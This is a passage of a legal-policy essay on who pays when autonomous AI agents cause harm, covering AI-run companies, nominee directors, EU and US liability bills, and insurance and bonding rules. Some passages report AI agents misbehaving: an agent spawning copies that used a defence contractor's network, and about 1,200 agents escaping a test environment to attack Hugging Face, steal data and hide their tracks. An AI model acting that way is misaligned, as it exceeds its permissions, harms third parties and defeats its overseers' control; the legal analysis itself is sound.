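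Each A-corp would have a private digital key for making signatures that nobody else can forge. The AI that manages the company would hold the key and could issue limited permissions to other AIs. It might let one read network settings but not change them, and let another spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the signature against a public register in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that a website is genuine. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the permission back to the A-corp and its owner.

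Arbel, Goldstein and Salib use a story set in 2030 to illustrate the two questions the scheme is meant to answer. A phone user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their home internet. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then, some of the AIs involved no longer exist.

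Police and courts need to know which human was behind each AI before they can decide whether anyone was careless. This link between an AI and a human has been called "thin" identity.

The other question, called "thick" identity, is which pieces of software count as a single agent. The answer matters if courts are to influence the agent directly, by taking away money or computing power that it needs for its goals. Suppose two copies have the same goal, and either can achieve it for both. Fining one copy won't change their behavior if the other keeps the money. The parent company in the running example could do much the same by keeping money in one subsidiary while the other is fined.

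Arbel, Goldstein and Salib leave open what an agent is and expect A-corps to sort this out themselves. An AI that controls a company's money has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because any other AI might waste the money or get the company sued. Companies that choose badly will run out of money and disappear. This argument assumes that AIs respond to financial losses roughly as business managers do, which nobody has tested at scale. It also assumes that the money stays in the company, though Arbel, Goldstein and Salib concede in a footnote that a human owner could pay all of it out as dividends and close the A-corp down.

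### An A-corp with $1,000

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would give the owners of A-corps limited liability. They argue that making people pay for harm they could not have prevented deters nothing, and that existing law already allows claims against people who are at fault. They also think limited liability would encourage people to register their agents.

Suppose an owner worth $20 million puts $1,000 into an A-corp, which runs the agent for the 40,000 households. After the erasure, each household can collect 2.5 cents from the company. The $150,000 precaution would have halved the risk, but it was worth only $10 a year to the A-corp. An owner who ran the agent personally under strict liability would have bought it, so limited liability makes the erasure twice as likely in this case.

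The households could still sue the owner for negligence, and the public register would make the owner easier to find than the owner of a Delaware LLC. But they would have to prove what the owner did wrong, and an owner who left every decision to an AI has done very little that a court can examine. The argument about deterrence is also incomplete, because an owner who cannot supervise an agent can still decide not to run it, or to run a safer one, and liability affects that decision.

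The argument about registration is weak for a different reason. An ordinary LLC offers the same protection without making its owner's name public, so a person who wants to limit liability has no reason to choose an A-corp. The authors expect that the law will eventually have to require A-corps for agents that deal with the public, which would make an incentive to register unnecessary.

They doubt that owners would create huge numbers of A-corps, because registration and funding cost money and AT&T has not split into millions of subsidiaries. However, the Ackermans put 300 taxis into 150 companies when the paperwork was done by hand. An AI could handle the paperwork for thousands of companies, and funding each one with $1,000 would not stop a wealthy owner.

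Low funding also weakens Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's plan to influence the AI itself. If the A-corp pays its earnings to its owner each month, a court can threaten the AI with losing little more than $1,000 and the business's value as a going concern. The three say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. On these figures, the case for limited liability already looks weak unless the law also requires A-corps to hold enough money or insurance.

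### Paying someone to be responsible

Argentina's responsible person and the A-corp's registered owner provide accountability only if the form names the right person. An industry already supplies nominee directors, who are paid to appear as a company's director while someone else makes the decisions. Nominees typically sign a power of attorney that gives control back to the real owner, and often an undated letter of resignation.

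In 2012 The Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified 28 people who had acted as nominee directors for more than 21,500 companies, an average of nearly 770 each, which is more than anyone can supervise. In most countries, nominees have the same legal duties as other directors, but someone who sues a nominee can recover no more than the nominee owns.

The fee gives a rough idea of how much that is. If the responsible person must personally cover whatever the company cannot pay, then at the agent's usual 2% yearly risk, someone with $1 million to lose would have to charge at least $20,000 a year. A fee of $500 would cover the risk only for someone with at most $25,000 to lose. If the law accepts any adult, companies will tend to hire people who have almost nothing.

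Registers of beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control companies, are meant to identify the people behind nominees. Britain opened one to the public in 2016, but for years the registrar accepted whatever companies reported. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found more than 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. Britain began to require identity checks in November 2025. The checks should remove such entries, but a nominee with a valid passport can pass them. A separate British register covers foreign companies that own property. In 2023 Arun Advani and colleagues found that information about the real owners of 71% of those properties was missing or not public.

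The firms that set up companies could check who their customers are. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether they do by posing as customers and writing to about 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. In almost half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for none. But firms in places known as tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. This suggests that checks can work if a government supervises the firms closely.

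AI-run companies also pose a problem for these registers. Under European money-laundering rules, a company that cannot identify any beneficial owner must name its senior managers instead. A company that has no members and is managed by an AI would have nobody to name as owner or manager.

| Arrangement | Who must be named | What a nominee could do |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware LLC | A registered agent | Accept legal papers, which is already an ordinary paid service |
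| Argentina's DAO, as first proposed | A legal representative and a promoter | Fill both roles, with unlimited liability only for obligations at formation |
| Argentina's August proposal | A responsible person or company | Take the post through a company with no money, unless the final text prevents it |
| A-corp | The human owner | Pose as the owner, if the register does not check who receives the profits |

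A legislature could make nominees less useful to hidden owners. Irish law generally limits a person to 25 directorships, which would at least stop one person from answering for hundreds of AI-run companies. Argentina's requirement of expertise could also help if the responsible person must have the power to stop the agent. The law could also keep hidden owners liable alongside the nominees they pay to take the post. A claimant would still have to find the owner, but bank records showing where the profits went are harder to fake than a name on a form.

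### Agents that never register

A register contains only the agents that someone chose to put there. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each running copy of an AI system should carry an identifier that leads to information about it. This would not require a new kind of company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would require agents that deal with the public to present an A-corp's credentials, and would require businesses to check them, as banks check new customers. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused.

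This could work well for purchases and payments, where an honest seller can refuse to deal with an unidentified agent. It works less well when both sides want secrecy, as the paper acknowledges. It also works less well when the victim never dealt with the agent and so had no chance to check its credentials, as when a drone crashes into a house.

The digital key also creates a loophole. In *How to Count AIs*, an action is legally an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. That rule makes sense for contracts, because a supplier can check whether an AI had authority to buy. Applied to harm, it would reward an owner whose agents left dangerous actions unsigned. If the agent erased the households' files without using the key, the A-corp could deny that the erasure was its act. Courts would need to accept other evidence, such as whose account paid for the computing power.

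Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect unregistered agents to have trouble buying computing power, since a seller would prefer a customer it could sue. But a seller who takes payment in advance has little need to sue. Governments could require cloud companies to identify their customers, which would cover agents that rent large amounts of computing power but not a small agent running on someone's home computer.

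## Laws that place liability on a named party

Victims can use a register to find out which company is behind an agent. A legislature can go further and decide in advance which company pays for a given kind of harm. Lawyers use the term "channelling" for rules that place liability on one designated party regardless of contract terms.

Nuclear power is the clearest example. Under Japanese law, the operator of a nuclear plant must compensate victims of an accident without proof of fault, and its suppliers owe them nothing. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, victims could claim compensation from the operator, Tepco, but not from General Electric, Toshiba or Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. Victims did not have to work out whose mistake caused the accident, and the suppliers did not each have to insure against such claims.

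Channelling works less well when the law names a company that owns very little. The international rules on oil spills place liability on a tanker's registered owner and protect the company that charters the ship, unless that company acted intentionally or recklessly. When the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, its registered owner was a Maltese company with no other ship, and its charterer was a subsidiary of the French oil company Total. France's highest court did not hold Total liable until 2012, when it found that Total had been reckless in vetting the ship.

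In the running example, if a law named only the subsidiary, the households would get $25 each and lose the tort claims they might now have against the parent, leaving them worse off than with no law. If the law named the parent, the parent would have the full $20 million at stake and would gain by paying for the $150,000 precaution. Most recent laws and proposals on AI name the developer, but few free the other companies from liability as completely as nuclear law does.

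### The EU's list of liable companies

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the Product Liability Directive, will replace the European Union's 1985 rules on defective products for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product, whether installed or used online, unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity. If a product is less safe than people are entitled to expect and causes harm, the manufacturer is liable even if it was careful.

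The directive names several companies, in an order that depends mainly on whether the victim can find a responsible company inside the EU. Suppose the 40,000 households live in the EU and the parent company is American.

| Company | When it is liable | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a company that has the product made or puts its own brand on it | Always | The parent, and the reseller if it sells the agent under its own name |
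| Maker of a component | If the component was defective and made the whole product defective | The supplier of the underlying model, if the parent had bought one from outside |
| Importer and authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU | The subsidiary, if it is the EU company that first puts the agent on the market there |
| Fulfilment service, which stores, packs or ships goods for others | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there | Nobody, because the agent is a download |
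| Distributor | If no company higher on the list is identifiable in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month | The reseller |
| Online marketplace | On the same conditions as a distributor, and only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace or someone under its control supplied the product | The marketplace |

Under these rules, if vendors like those in *Bolger* and *McMillan* had no importer or representative in the EU, Amazon would be liable as a fulfilment service, and nobody would need to decide whether it was a seller.

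When several companies are liable, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them. Contracts cannot limit that liability towards the victim, so the reseller's $100 cap would have no effect on these claims. The companies can still divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

The directive's most useful change for the households is that it treats the destruction of data as damage in its own right, so they would not have to argue about whether files are property or whether their loss is purely financial. The 1985 rules also excluded property damage below €500, which is more than the $500 each household lost, and the new directive has no minimum. It excludes data that people use even partly for work, so a household that kept business accounts among its photographs could not claim for the accounts. Nor could a household claim for files it can restore from a backup at no cost.

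The households would still have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused their loss. Once their claim is plausible, a court can order the parent to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the parent refuses, or if the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, though the parent can try to rebut the presumption. Under a separate EU law, a consumer organisation can bring one claim on behalf of everyone, which is far more practical than 40,000 separate claims for $500 each.

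Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. They cannot use this defence if the defect came from software or updates under their control, so a parent company that keeps updating its agent remains liable for defects the updates introduce. The parent might still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers are likely to use this second defence often, because they cannot fully predict how their models will behave, but countries have some power to remove it.

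The lower part of the list is easier to defeat with a shell company. A reseller avoids liability as a distributor by naming a responsible company in the EU, even if that company has no money. Here the reseller would name the subsidiary. This matters little as long as the households can collect from the parent as manufacturer. But if the parent were in a country whose courts would not enforce an EU judgment, the households would be left with the subsidiary's $1 million.

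If the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, the directive allows but does not require governments to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably one that does not use public money.

EU governments have until December 9, 2026 to pass the national laws that put this directive into effect. In a country that misses the deadline, the households could not rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts would have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed, but a fixed €500 minimum leaves them little room to do so. The households might then have to sue their government for the loss its delay caused.

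### California and the AI LEAD Act

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the system caused it autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else, so the law does not settle which of several companies should pay. The parent could not defend itself against the households by arguing that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that the reseller had switched off a confirmation step.

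The *AI LEAD Act*, a federal bill, would go much further. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it as *S. 2937* on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It has not become law.

Under the bill, a *developer* is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. The parent in the running example owns the agent, so it would be a developer even if all the engineers worked for another company. A developer is liable for careless design or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, and for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. It is liable for such a defect even if it was careful and had no contract with the victim.

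To show that a design was defective, the households would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. They could point to the $150,000 precaution. The bill's definition of design also includes the system's unexpected behaviours, so the parent could not easily argue that nobody designed the agent to erase files. Financial injury counts as harm, and there is no minimum loss.

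The bill makes contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. The rule applies to the developer's contracts with deployers and to the terms that customers accept. What counts as an unreasonable limit is open to dispute. A court might uphold a cap that two large companies had negotiated, but a $100 cap on a $500 consumer loss is harder to defend.

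The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for someone else's use, so the subsidiary that runs the service is a deployer. A deployer is normally liable only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer is missing from the lawsuit because it is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer may owe everything the developer would have owed. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer.

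The court must release a deployer that did nothing wrong itself if the developer is in the lawsuit and can satisfy "any likely judgment". A developer with $14 million could pay its ordinary bills but not a $20 million claim, so the court would not release the deployer. This is a better test than insolvency alone because it compares the developer's assets with the harm, as Shavell's model does.

The court could still release the deployer too early, because a developer that looks able to pay at the start of a case might go bankrupt before the end. The households might be able to sue the deployer again, since the four-year time limit for claims stops running while the case is in progress, but the bill has no rule for bringing back a released deployer.

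The rule also helps only if the deployer has more money than the developer. If the parent moved the agent and its engineers into a company with few assets, the substitute defendant would be the subsidiary with $1 million. The reseller might also be a substitute defendant if a court decided that selling the agent amounts to operating it for other people's use.

Foreign developers would have to appoint a representative in the United States before offering an AI system there. The representative would have to be a permanent US resident who agrees to accept legal papers, and the Attorney General would keep a public list of representatives. If a foreign developer appointed nobody, the Attorney General could ask a court to keep its systems out of the country. This would make it easier to sue companies like the vendors who never answered in the Amazon cases. But the representative would not have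 to pay the judgment, so victims would still need to find the developer's assets.

### Two model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. One of them, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat the most capable AI models as products under state law and their developers as the manufacturers. Every developer that contributed to a model would count as a manufacturer, for example if one trained it and another gave it new abilities.

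Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable for harm caused by a defective model if their own conduct contributed to it. Distributors include resellers and companies that host a model for others. A developer could avoid liability by proving that the harm was caused by someone else's alteration of the model, and that it could not reasonably have foreseen that alteration. Ordinary customisation would not count as such an alteration.

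The bill would also void any contract that requires another company in the chain to cover the developer's liability under the bill, whether the companies signed it before or after the harm. Such an indemnity could bankrupt a small reseller. If the parent paid the households $20 million, it could still ask the reseller to contribute, but only in proportion to the reseller's part in causing the harm.

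Terms that cap liability or specify the court would be void too. But a state cannot easily override the federal protection for arbitration clauses, so households that had accepted the reseller's terms might still have to arbitrate. The AI LEAD Act has an advantage here because Congress can make an exception to its own law.

Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports, logs of the model's behaviour and other records for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have supported the victim's case. These provisions may be as valuable to the households as the liability rule, because the households would need the parent's release logs to prove almost anything.

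Two limits could still defeat the households' claim. The bill covers only models that can work across at least two areas, such as language and planning, and that could cause deaths, serious injuries or major disruption if they ran without human control. A file manager that runs on a powerful general-purpose model would probably be covered, but one that runs on a small purpose-built model would not. Existing state law would also still determine which losses count. In a state that does not allow product claims for purely financial loss, calling the model a product would not help people who had lost only files.

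The second model bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), is closer to nuclear law. It would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for catastrophes, and victims would not have to prove a defect. The bill exempts resellers, deployers, cloud providers and ordinary users if they are independent of the developer, though victims could still sue these companies under other laws. A developer that releases its model for anyone to download would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release.

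A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months. The households' $20 million loss is 2% of the property-damage threshold. At $500 per household, the agent would have to erase the files of more than two million households to exceed that threshold, and a court would have to accept that files are property.

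A high threshold makes sense for a rule that requires neither fault nor defect, because it keeps developers from having to pay for every mistake. But it limits the rule to the losses that developers are least able to pay in full, and the ARCH Act does not require them to set aside money or carry insurance.

### Proposals after the agent break-ins

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that in one of the break-ins during testing in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment, targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to steal data and cover their tracks.

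The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a system, because prosecutors must prove that someone meant to gain unauthorised access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not expect charges under the current wording. Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity lawyer, disagrees, arguing that only the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they were capable of it. That is a good argument that later companies were careless, but a company can know that an agent might break in without intending it to.

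Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the hacking law. They announced it on October 1, 2026, in a press release that Targeted News Service carried, and Graham (2026) reported that day in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it. As 葉 describes the bill, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to set up reasonable safeguards. Operators would be liable only if they knowingly ran an agent that would recklessly cause damage. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

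Murphy has said executives might go to prison. That threat would work even if the company had no money, since limited liability does not protect people from punishment for their own crimes. But it would be hard to carry out, because prosecutors would have to show what a particular executive knew.

The bill would probably not help the 40,000 households. They installed the agent and gave it access to their files, so the parent company would call the erasure a malfunction rather than a break-in. The existing law also requires a victim who sues over financial losses alone to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which the households could reach only by adding theirs together.

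Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the difficulty of proving intent is a reason to make developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since taken up that approach in the CLAIM Act, which she released as a draft (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on October 7 that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause. Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

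Under strict liability, victims of an escaped agent would not have to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory. The households' position is less clear because, although they had no contract with the parent company, they were using the agent themselves. A court might therefore not regard them as third parties in the same sense as Hugging Face.

### The case for protecting developers

The Trump administration opposes most new rules for AI but supports liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, defending existing law, told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, also told Axios that consumer-protection and product-liability law can already handle much of the problem. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is less confident.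 He warns, Stanciuc reports, that an agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects the administration's position to lead to conflicts over who pays.

Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill in the state senate, takes the opposite approach to the ARCH Act. It would protect developers of the largest models from liability for "critical harms", which include 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published reports on its safety, security and transparency. OpenAI supported the bill.

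The ARCH Act would make a developer pay for a billion-dollar disaster even if it had been careful, while SB 3444 would protect it even if it had been careless. Supporters of a shield can argue that no company could insure against such a disaster, and that the public gets published safety reports in return. But a company may not follow the report it publishes. The shield would also leave victims to sue companies further down the chain, which usually have less money. The households' loss is far too small for the shield to apply, so they would keep their ordinary claims.

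Critics also worry that developer liability would hurt the industry. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Open-ended liability threatens small developers most, and some may leave the market to the few companies that can afford the lawsuits. This objection is serious, but it is weaker where the expected harm from a developer's product exceeds the product's value.

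A more persuasive argument is that developers often do not control how customers use a model. Whoever builds an agent chooses its permissions, and whoever runs it chooses which files and passwords it can reach. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, the company that trained the model had not stored the access token or designed the host's deletion command. If the developer always pays, the other companies have less reason to be careful.

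Suppose the reseller in the running example could switch on automatic backups for $40,000 a year, which would cut the households' expected annual loss from $400,000 to $200,000. If only the parent is liable, the reseller gains nothing from backups. But the parent would save $200,000 a year, so it has good reason to require backups in its contracts or to pay for them. Placing liability on the developer can therefore still lead companies further down the chain to take precautions, as long as the developer can bargain with them.

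That solution fails when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because the developer has no contract with the people who run it. The developer also knows this when it chooses to publish. A reasonable compromise is to hold the developer liable for weaknesses in the model itself and the customer liable for changes the developer could not have foreseen. The AI LEAD Act and the first model bill both do roughly this. Their rules seem fairer to developers than strict liability for every use, while giving victims more recourse than SB 3444 would.

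### Naming the company before the harm

Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 before many self-driving cars were on its roads. The Act allows the government to authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if a company takes responsibility for the way it drives. This company, called the authorised self-driving entity, will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. It must be of good repute and financial standing, and capable of doing the job. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

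A person in the driving seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The authorised company must keep the vehicle safe, and it can lose its authorisation or face a fine if it fails. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. A 2018 law makes the car's insurer pay people the car injures, so they will not normally have to sue the company. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever is responsible.

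The main advantage of this approach is that the government approves the company in charge before any accident, so nobody has to investigate a chain of companies afterwards to identify it. The company also cannot quietly hand its role to a shell, because authorisation depends on the government's assessment of the company that holds it.

A similar law for AI agents would need a more precise financial test, because a company with $14 million could seem to be in good financial standing and still skip the $150,000 precaution. The regulator would need to compare the company's assets with the harm its agent could do. It would also have far more products to review than a car regulator does, because a small firm can build a new agent in a day. Approval would be more practical if the law required it only for agents that could cause very large losses.

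### Shells, affiliates and buyers

None of these laws and bills makes a parent company liable simply for owning the named company. The two model bills come closest, treating an affiliate as a developer if it controls the developer, or is under common control with it, through "day-to-day managerial authority" over developing, training, evaluating or releasing AI models. The definition excludes passive investors, lenders and licensors.

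The parent in the running example could benefit from that exception. If it moved its engineers into a second subsidiary, it could call itself a passive licensor, and the households would have to prove that the parent's managers still made the daily decisions. They would need much the same evidence as in *Bestfoods* and *Vedanta*, although the duty to keep records would make it easier to get.

The parent would find the AI LEAD Act harder to avoid in this way, because the Act defines anyone who owns an AI system as a developer. To escape liability, the parent would also have to transfer the software, worth $30 million, to the new company. The households suing that company could then ask a court to have the software sold. To prevent them from collecting the proceeds, the parent would need a further arrangement, such as a large loan to the new company that gave the parent first claim on the software.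 A rule based on ownership is therefore harder to avoid than one based on daily management, because the liable company tends to own something valuable.

Sales to outsiders leave a bigger gap, because the EU directive, the AI LEAD Act and both model bills have no rule for a company that buys an agent that has already caused harm. The first model bill counts anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a model as a developer, so a buyer could be responsible for what the agent does after the sale. Under the ARCH Act, a developer must also have carried out or directed a very large training run, so a buyer that had trained nothing might not be covered at all. A court would probably not read either definition to cover harm from before the sale. Victims would have to rely on successor liability and fraudulent-transfer law, and a bankruptcy court could still approve a sale free of their claims,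 as Character.AI's buyer has requested.

### The rules applied to the 40,000 households

The table assumes that the parent has at least $20 million and that the households can prove a defect or carelessness where the rule requires it. The EU row also assumes that the households live in the EU.

| Law or proposal | Whom the households can sue | Can that company pay $20 million? | How restructuring could defeat the rule |
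|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (products marketed after December 9, 2026) | The parent as manufacturer; the subsidiary if it imports the agent | The parent can; the subsidiary has $1 million | A shell develops the agent abroad and another imports it, though a parent that has the agent made may still count as the manufacturer |
| California AB 316 (in force) | Whoever is liable under other law | Only if that is the parent | Existing devices still work, because the law only removes a defence |
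| AI LEAD Act (introduced September 2025) | The parent as owner; the subsidiary if the parent cannot answer for the harm | The parent can | The parent moves the software and engineers to a new company and keeps first claim on its assets |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (model bill) | The parent, and others that helped to cause the harm, if the model is capable enough and state law covers lost files | The parent can | The parent becomes a passive licensor and leaves daily decisions to a subsidiary |
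| ARCH Act (model bill) | Nobody. Threshold excludes the claim: property damage must exceed $1 billion | Does not arise | No restructuring needed for a $20 million loss |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (announced October 2026) | The parent, but only if a court treats the erasure as hacking | The parent can | A shell becomes the developer |
| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | The parent as developer, if people who use an agent count as third parties | The parent can | A shell becomes the developer, unless the final text covers affiliates |
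| Illinois SB 3444 (state bill) | The parent under ordinary law. Threshold excludes the shield: it starts at $1 billion of property damage | The parent can | Existing devices still work |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (full start planned for 2027) | Nobody, because it covers only vehicles; a similar law for agents would name an approved company | Only if the regulator compares its assets with the possible harm | The approved company pays out its money after approval, unless the regulator keeps checking |

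## Requiring money behind the responsible company

Most of the laws and bills described so far name a responsible company without requiring it to have any money. A legislature can add a financial security requirement, which is a duty to hold insurance, capital, a bond or a guarantee before carrying on a risky activity. The company then has to show, before anyone is hurt, that it can pay.

Compulsory insurance puts an insurer's money behind the company in return for a premium. A minimum capital rule makes the company keep enough money of its own. With a bond, a bank or insurer promises to pay if the company does not. It can reclaim the money from the company, so it usually checks the company's finances first and may ask for collateral. A parent guarantee makes the parent company give up limited liability for a particular risk. In an industry pool, companies in the same business pay for each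 other's accidents. A public compensation fund pays victims from a tax or levy.

### What the subsidiary would do

The subsidiary in the running example has only $1 million to lose, so it skips the $150,000 precaution. Compulsory insurance for the full $20 million would make the precaution worthwhile if the insurer could check for it and halve the $400,000 premium in return.

If the law required only $10 million of cover, the precaution would cut the premium by $100,000 and the expected loss of the subsidiary's own $1 million by $10,000. The total saving of $110,000 would be less than the precaution would cost. The required cover would have to reach $14 million before the precaution paid for itself.

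| Requirement | Yearly saving from the $150,000 precaution | Does the subsidiary take it? | What each household receives after an erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | No | $25 |
| $10 million of insurance, priced by care | $110,000 | No | $275 |
| $20 million of insurance, priced by care | $200,000 | Yes | $500 |
| $20 million of insurance at a flat premium | $0 | No | $500 |
| $15 million of its own capital | $150,000 | Just | $375 |
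| A parent guarantee for $20 million | $200,000, which the parent saves | Yes, if the parent tells it to | $500 |
| A public fund that charges everyone the same fee | $0 | No | $500 |

A capital requirement gives the subsidiary a reason to be careful without anyone having to monitor its care, because its own money is at stake. But if investors wanted a return five percentage points higher than the idle money could earn, holding an extra $14 million would cost $700,000 a year, twice the combined cost of the insurance and the precaution. A regulator would also have to keep checking that the owners had not withdrawn the money. Britain's test of financial standing for self-driving car companies has the same difficulty.

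The insurance requirement also affects the parent indirectly. The subsidiary breaks even after paying its $2.6 million licence fee, so it cannot cover another $350,000 for the premium and the precaution unless the reseller pays more or the parent accepts a lower fee of about $2.25 million. Splitting the subsidiary into twenty companies would not help the parent if each had to insure the $1 million of harm its 2,000 households could suffer, because the total cover would still be $20 million. New York's minimum taxi insurance worked less well because it stayed at $10,000 however severe the injury.

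### Bonds for Texas oil wells

An oil company is supposed to plug the wells it abandons, but a bankrupt company leaves the job to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law extending its bond requirement to every oil and gas operator. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this schedule to measure the law's effects, comparing firms that already had a bond with similar firms that did not yet need one in the same month.

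Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that 28.3% of the smallest fifth of firms left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share went from 7.0% to 7.1%. Departing firms abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

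The blowout figure is the least certain, because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to firms from the records, and something else could have changed across Texas at the same time. The evidence on abandoned wells is stronger, because it comes from individual firms and the fall was sharp. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set prices based on a driller's finances and safety record. The small drillers with the worst records closed, and much of their production moved to larger firms that followed the rules.

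The bonds were small: an operator could cover up to ten wells with a single $25,000 bond, while plugging just one well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. A bond that small gives a driller little reason to plug ten wells. Much of the effect therefore probably came from screening, since a firm that no bank or insurer would back could not renew its licence.

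Screening did not solve the problem. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 inactive wells in the state had no established owner, because the company was bankrupt or no longer existed. Other states have similar problems. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with plugging costs in 13 states and found that in 11 of those states the bonds were too low to cover plugging the average abandoned well.

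Owners can also transfer a well before they have to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells earning little money were especially likely to move to firms with lower revenue. After a transfer, wells produced about as much as before but were less likely to be plugged. Similarly, an AI developer could sell an old agent to a small company that cannot afford to maintain it, even though the agent still has users. A financial security requirement would have to apply again at each sale, with the amount based on the harm the agent could still do.

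### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

The table above depends heavily on whether premiums reflect how careful the policyholder is. A policy change in Michigan makes it possible to test this. From the late 1980s, federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that let owners meet this requirement for a small fee, typically about $100 per tank a year, which was the same for new and rusting tanks. A fuel tax covered most of the funds' costs.

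By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) lists one insurer's rates, which ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, with discounts for better leak detection.

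In the published version of the study, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the two neighbouring states. This meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, saving about $400 million in clean-up costs at $125,000 per leak. Owners mostly responded by replacing or closing the tanks most likely to leak.

Owners might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, which would make private insurance look better than it was. This seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, because inspectors test for leaks when a tank closes and the penalty for not reporting one was $11,000 a day. A bigger problem is that installation dates were missing for about half of the tanks in Illinois and nearly two thirds in Indiana, so the researchers had to estimate how many tanks were in use there.

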